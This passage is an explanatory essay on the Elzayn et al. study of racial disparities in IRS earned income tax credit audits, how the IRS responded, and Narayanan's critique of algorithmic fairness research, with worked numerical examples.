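$$\Pr(\text{Black}\mid F,S,G)\;\propto\;\Pr(F\mid \text{Black})\,\Pr(S\mid \text{Black})\,\Pr(G\mid \text{Black})\,\Pr(\text{Black}).$$

$F$, $S$ and $G$ are the first name, surname and neighborhood. The same product for non-Black people gives a second number, and dividing both by their sum turns them into probabilities. The formula assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

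Elzayn and colleagues couldn't tell from these probabilities which of the audited taxpayers were Black, so they calculated the gap in two ways. Suppose the IRS audits 20 of 1,000 taxpayers who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and eight of another 1,000 who each have a 20% chance.

- The *probabilistic* estimate splits the audits according to these chances. It attributes $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 8 = 17.6$ audits to Black taxpayers and 10.4 to the others. Since each race has an expected 1,000 people, the gap is 0.72 percentage points.
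- The *linear* estimate draws a straight line through the two audit rates, 2% and 0.8%, and extends it to people who are certainly Black or certainly not. This gives rates of 2.4% and 0.4%, a gap of 2 points.

The first estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is too high if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability face more audits. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates when both conditions hold. To check the conditions, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where voters had reported their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants.

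| Taxpayers, 2014 | Average audit rate | Gap, probabilistic estimate | Gap, linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

Overall, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. In Fortune's (2024) summary of the result for the credit, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits.

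Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, so they would face more audits even if the IRS treated all claimants alike. In the main breakdown, this accounts for about a fifth of the overall gap, while differences in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants account for 70% to 73%. Under other reasonable breakdowns, the second share ranges from 32% to 83%. The gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In that group, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for non-Black men.

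### Why a system that ignores race produced the gap

A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. It uses rules and risk scores but not race, and no person reviews its selections.

Black claimants might face more audits because they underreport more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this because of the selective labels problem, but the random audits can help. Elzayn and colleagues combined almost 72,000 of them from five years. For people in group $j$ who underreport by amount $k$, the audit rate is

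$$\Pr(\text{audit}\mid j,k)=\frac{\Pr(k\mid \text{audit},j)\,\Pr(\text{audit}\mid j)}{\Pr(k\mid j)}.$$

The audit rate among claimants with a given amount of missing tax is the share of claimants for whom ordinary audits find that amount, divided by the share for whom random audits find it. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, and a fifth of the audits in each group find between $2,000 and $3,000 of missing tax. Ordinary audits then find this amount for 0.6% of Black claimants and 0.2% of others. If random audits find it for 15% of Black claimants and 10% of others, the audit rates among claimants missing this amount are 4% and 2%. Underreporting would then explain part of the threefold difference in overall audit rates, but a twofold difference would remain.

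In the real data, underreporting was somewhat higher among Black claimants. But when claimants were divided into ten groups by how much tax they underreported, the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every group, so differences in the total amount underreported can't explain the gap in audit rates.

Much of the explanation is what the program looks for. For example, one claimant might wrongly receive $3,000 for a nephew who lives elsewhere, while another hides business income and underpays by $7,000, of which only $2,000 is wrongly claimed credit. A program that looks for wrongly claimed credits would pick the first person, and one that looks for all missing tax would pick the second. Elzayn and colleagues found that errors about children were more common on Black claimants' returns, while the claimants who underreported most were disproportionately non-Black and often had business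 income. In their simulations, looking for wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, while looking for all missing tax led to fewer audits of them than of others.

Elzayn and colleagues compare this with a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and others, who linked racial gaps in a health care setting to an algorithm that predicted spending on patients instead of their health. If less is spent on one group's care than on another's for the same illness, such an algorithm will underestimate the first group's needs even if it predicts spending perfectly.

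In the simulations, targeting all missing tax also increased the amount found, so fairness didn't appear to reduce the total recovered by audits. However, Elzayn and colleagues kept the number of audits the same, and business audits take longer. If checking a child's address takes two hours and finds $3,000, and checking business accounts takes ten hours and finds $7,000, the business audit finds more per case but less per hour. An agency with a fixed number of auditors has to consider both.

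### Poor data, tax preparers and missing staff

The program's information about families was also worse for some groups. The program uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and a father who is missing from those records can look like someone claiming another person's child. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the father's Social Security number is missing more often for Black and Hispanic children than for white children. The IRS has filled in many of the missing numbers, mainly for mothers.

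GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some of the IRS audit program's risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The program's main performance measure was the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave a return as it was. Correcting a $50 mistake counts as much as recovering $5,000 under this measure, so it gives the IRS little reason to look for larger amounts.

The IRS has also blamed dishonest tax preparers who file false claims for clients, often in poor communities. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) includes agency figures showing that Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers, so they were about 1.4 times as likely as others to use one. Even if the IRS audited only these preparers' clients, all at the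 same rate, the gap would be much smaller than the one Elzayn and colleagues found.

The figures for Hispanic taxpayers are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. They made up 25% of claimants and 39% of high-risk preparers' clients, yet the committee reports that they are audited at a lower rate than Black taxpayers. The committee couldn't verify that preparers had contributed to the gap.

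Staffing probably also influenced how the agency divided its audits. Between 2010 and 2021, its budget fell by more than 22% while the number of returns grew by over 15 million. It lost more of the senior staff who handle complicated audits than of the staff who handle EITC audits. The committee also says that Congress and government watchdogs, worried about improper payments, pushed for more audits of the credit.

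### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to a senator that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings. In *Prepared Remarks* that September, Werfel (2023) promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits, an updated scoring system, two trials of new selection methods and more action against dishonest preparers.

The number of EITC audits fell quickly. TIGTA counted the audits started by the division that handles most of them:

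| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC audits | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| Total | 248,133 | 246,628 |

EITC audits fell by 53%, but the total number of audits hardly changed because the division moved its staff to other returns. Nearly all the audits it had planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000. The table therefore doesn't show a shift in audits from poor taxpayers to rich ones, although the IRS was trying to increase audits of the rich in other divisions. TIGTA considers the drop a sign that the IRS was more likely to meet a Treasury order about audit rates for incomes below $400,000, but the nearly constant total makes this less convincing.

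Cutting the number of audits also changes some measures of the gap more than others. If the IRS had halved every EITC claimant's chance of an audit in 2014 and changed nothing else, the audit rate would have fallen from about 3% to 1.5% for Black claimants and from about 1% to 0.5% for other claimants, by the probabilistic estimates. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been audited at almost three times the rate of others. Among all taxpayers, the ratio of the Black audit rate to the rate for others would have fallen from 2.9 to about 2.2.

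Narrowing the ratio among claimants requires selecting different people. The IRS began using the updated scoring system in 2024. One trial tests a machine-learning model that could replace the existing rules for checking eligibility. The other looks for false business expenses, an idea that follows from Elzayn and colleagues' work. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from these changes and no target for reducing the gap. The advisory committee had also been unable to tell whether the changes would work.

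IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their race. This is close to requiring equal discovery rates. TIGTA doubted that the IRS could measure noncompliance by race, but Elzayn and colleagues had done so by combining random audits with estimated race. They needed five years of random audits to get enough data, so an annual check would be much less precise.

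The changes had other causes besides the study. Werfel said that the IRS had developed the new scoring system between 2020 and 2022, before the first version of the study came out in January 2023. In August 2022, the Treasury had already ordered the agency not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. But when Werfel announced the cut in mail audits, he cited the study's finding that they were a major cause of the gap, so the research probably influenced that decision.

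Since then, staff cuts have affected audits of every kind. CFO Brew reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its audit and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026. New audits of individual returns fell 30% from fiscal 2024 to 2025. The research unit that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 people who had worked on AI, according to FedScoop, although the IRS later rehired some of the staff it had dismissed. Losing researchers could make it harder for the IRS to tell whether its changes worked.

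The IRS's *Compliance presence*, a summary of its 2025 data, gives audit rates for people with high incomes but no figures by race. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 6.6% of people with incomes of at least $10 million and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income taxpayers are the least likely to be audited.

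### Has fairness research prevented much harm?

The IRS case is relevant to a broader dispute about the value of this research. Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped write a textbook on the subject, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that a decade of work on fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions.

Narayanan mainly objects that comparing groups leaves out too much. In 2016, journalists found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people for crimes they haven't committed even if these error rates were equal. He also describes hiring software that its makers advertise as having passed tests for bias, although there is little evidence that it can identify good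 workers. The burden falls mostly on applicants for low-paid jobs, which the usual fairness measures don't capture because each covers only one system at a time.

Narayanan gives three reasons why correcting a statistical gap often fails to solve the problem:

- The gap may be a symptom of a deeper fault in an institution.
- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision. In the Netherlands, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021.
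- Society may disagree about how much inequality to accept. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency, and no formula can determine how far a company should go to offset the effects of past discrimination.

All three apply to tax audits. Complicated rules about children and a shortage of experienced auditors contributed to the gap in audit rates, so changing the scores alone wouldn't remove its causes. Someone of any race who misses a letter can lose a credit they were entitled to. The number of EITC audits has been a political issue since at least 1997. The IRS could also have equalized audit rates by auditing more low-income white and Hispanic families, but that wouldn't have helped anyone already facing an audit.

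Narayanan accepts that measuring discrimination has sometimes led to changes. Facebook adjusted how it delivers advertisements, Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applications after finding a gender bias in it, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, and says that companies and governments are usually willing to act when a discriminatory algorithm really is the cause of a problem.

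The IRS's response was larger than this account suggests. It started about 97,000 fewer EITC audits in a year, but the division added almost as many audits of other taxpayers. Whether this shift reduced the total harm depends on who those taxpayers were and how the audits affected them, which TIGTA's counts don't show.

The tax study also shows how a gap between groups can lead researchers to a deeper cause. Elzayn and colleagues began by comparing audit rates and came to question the decision to pursue wrongly claimed credits ahead of other missing tax. Narayanan would probably approve, since he regards fairness measures as warning signs that should prompt people to examine the whole system. His criticism applies much more strongly to an agency that adjusts its scores until a measure looks right and then stops.

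Narayanan's overall verdict is harder to test. A developer who finds a bias early and quietly fixes it, or never releases the system, prevents harm without leaving a public example. But an announced change may achieve nothing, and Narayanan refers readers to a later outside evaluation of Facebook's new method. Counting well-known cases could therefore underestimate or overestimate the benefit.

Narayanan also questions whether an agency should treat its amount of attention as fixed, because money spent on prediction could pay for more attention instead. Suppose an agency can afford 1,000 visits and finds an incident on 10% of visits to randomly chosen places. If a prediction model costs as much as 300 visits and raises the success rate to 14%, the agency would find 98 incidents in the remaining 700 visits, slightly fewer than the 100 it would find without the model.

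### Gaps that persist and gaps that grow

A gap in audit rates in a single year doesn't show that earlier audits widened it. Elzayn and colleagues repeated their analysis for tax years 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 and found results comparable to those for 2014. The gap therefore lasted at least eight years, but the results show no sign of the steady growth that a runaway feedback loop would produce.

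Feedback could still have helped maintain it if the IRS updates its risk scores mainly with results from the people it audits. The details of the scores are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much this matters, though the random audits should limit the problem.

Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits discourage some people from claiming benefits they qualify for. If Black families stopped claiming the credit after an audit, the measured gap could shrink while the families lost money. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people who stop claiming as well as those who continue.

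Most of Narayanan's examples also measure a single point in time. The figures for Amazon's delivery areas don't show whether the difference between neighborhoods was growing. An exception is a study from Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. White defendants benefited more than Black ones, mainly because judges in largely white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. So the gap widened after the scores came into use because of how judges responded to them, not because past decisions distorted the data. The case is only indirectly relevant to scarce attention, since releases aren't limited in number the way visits or calls are.

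The sharp cut in EITC audits could provide better evidence. If audits discourage false claims, fewer audits should lead to more false claims, and random audits in later years could show whether they rose equally in each group. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share of payments for refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. These figures cover several tax breaks and don't separate the effect of the cut from other changes, so only their timing might suggest that it encouraged false claims. They also don't show which groups received the improper payments. The increase could still affect who gets audited, since concern about improper payments was one of the pressures that led the IRS to focus on the EITC.
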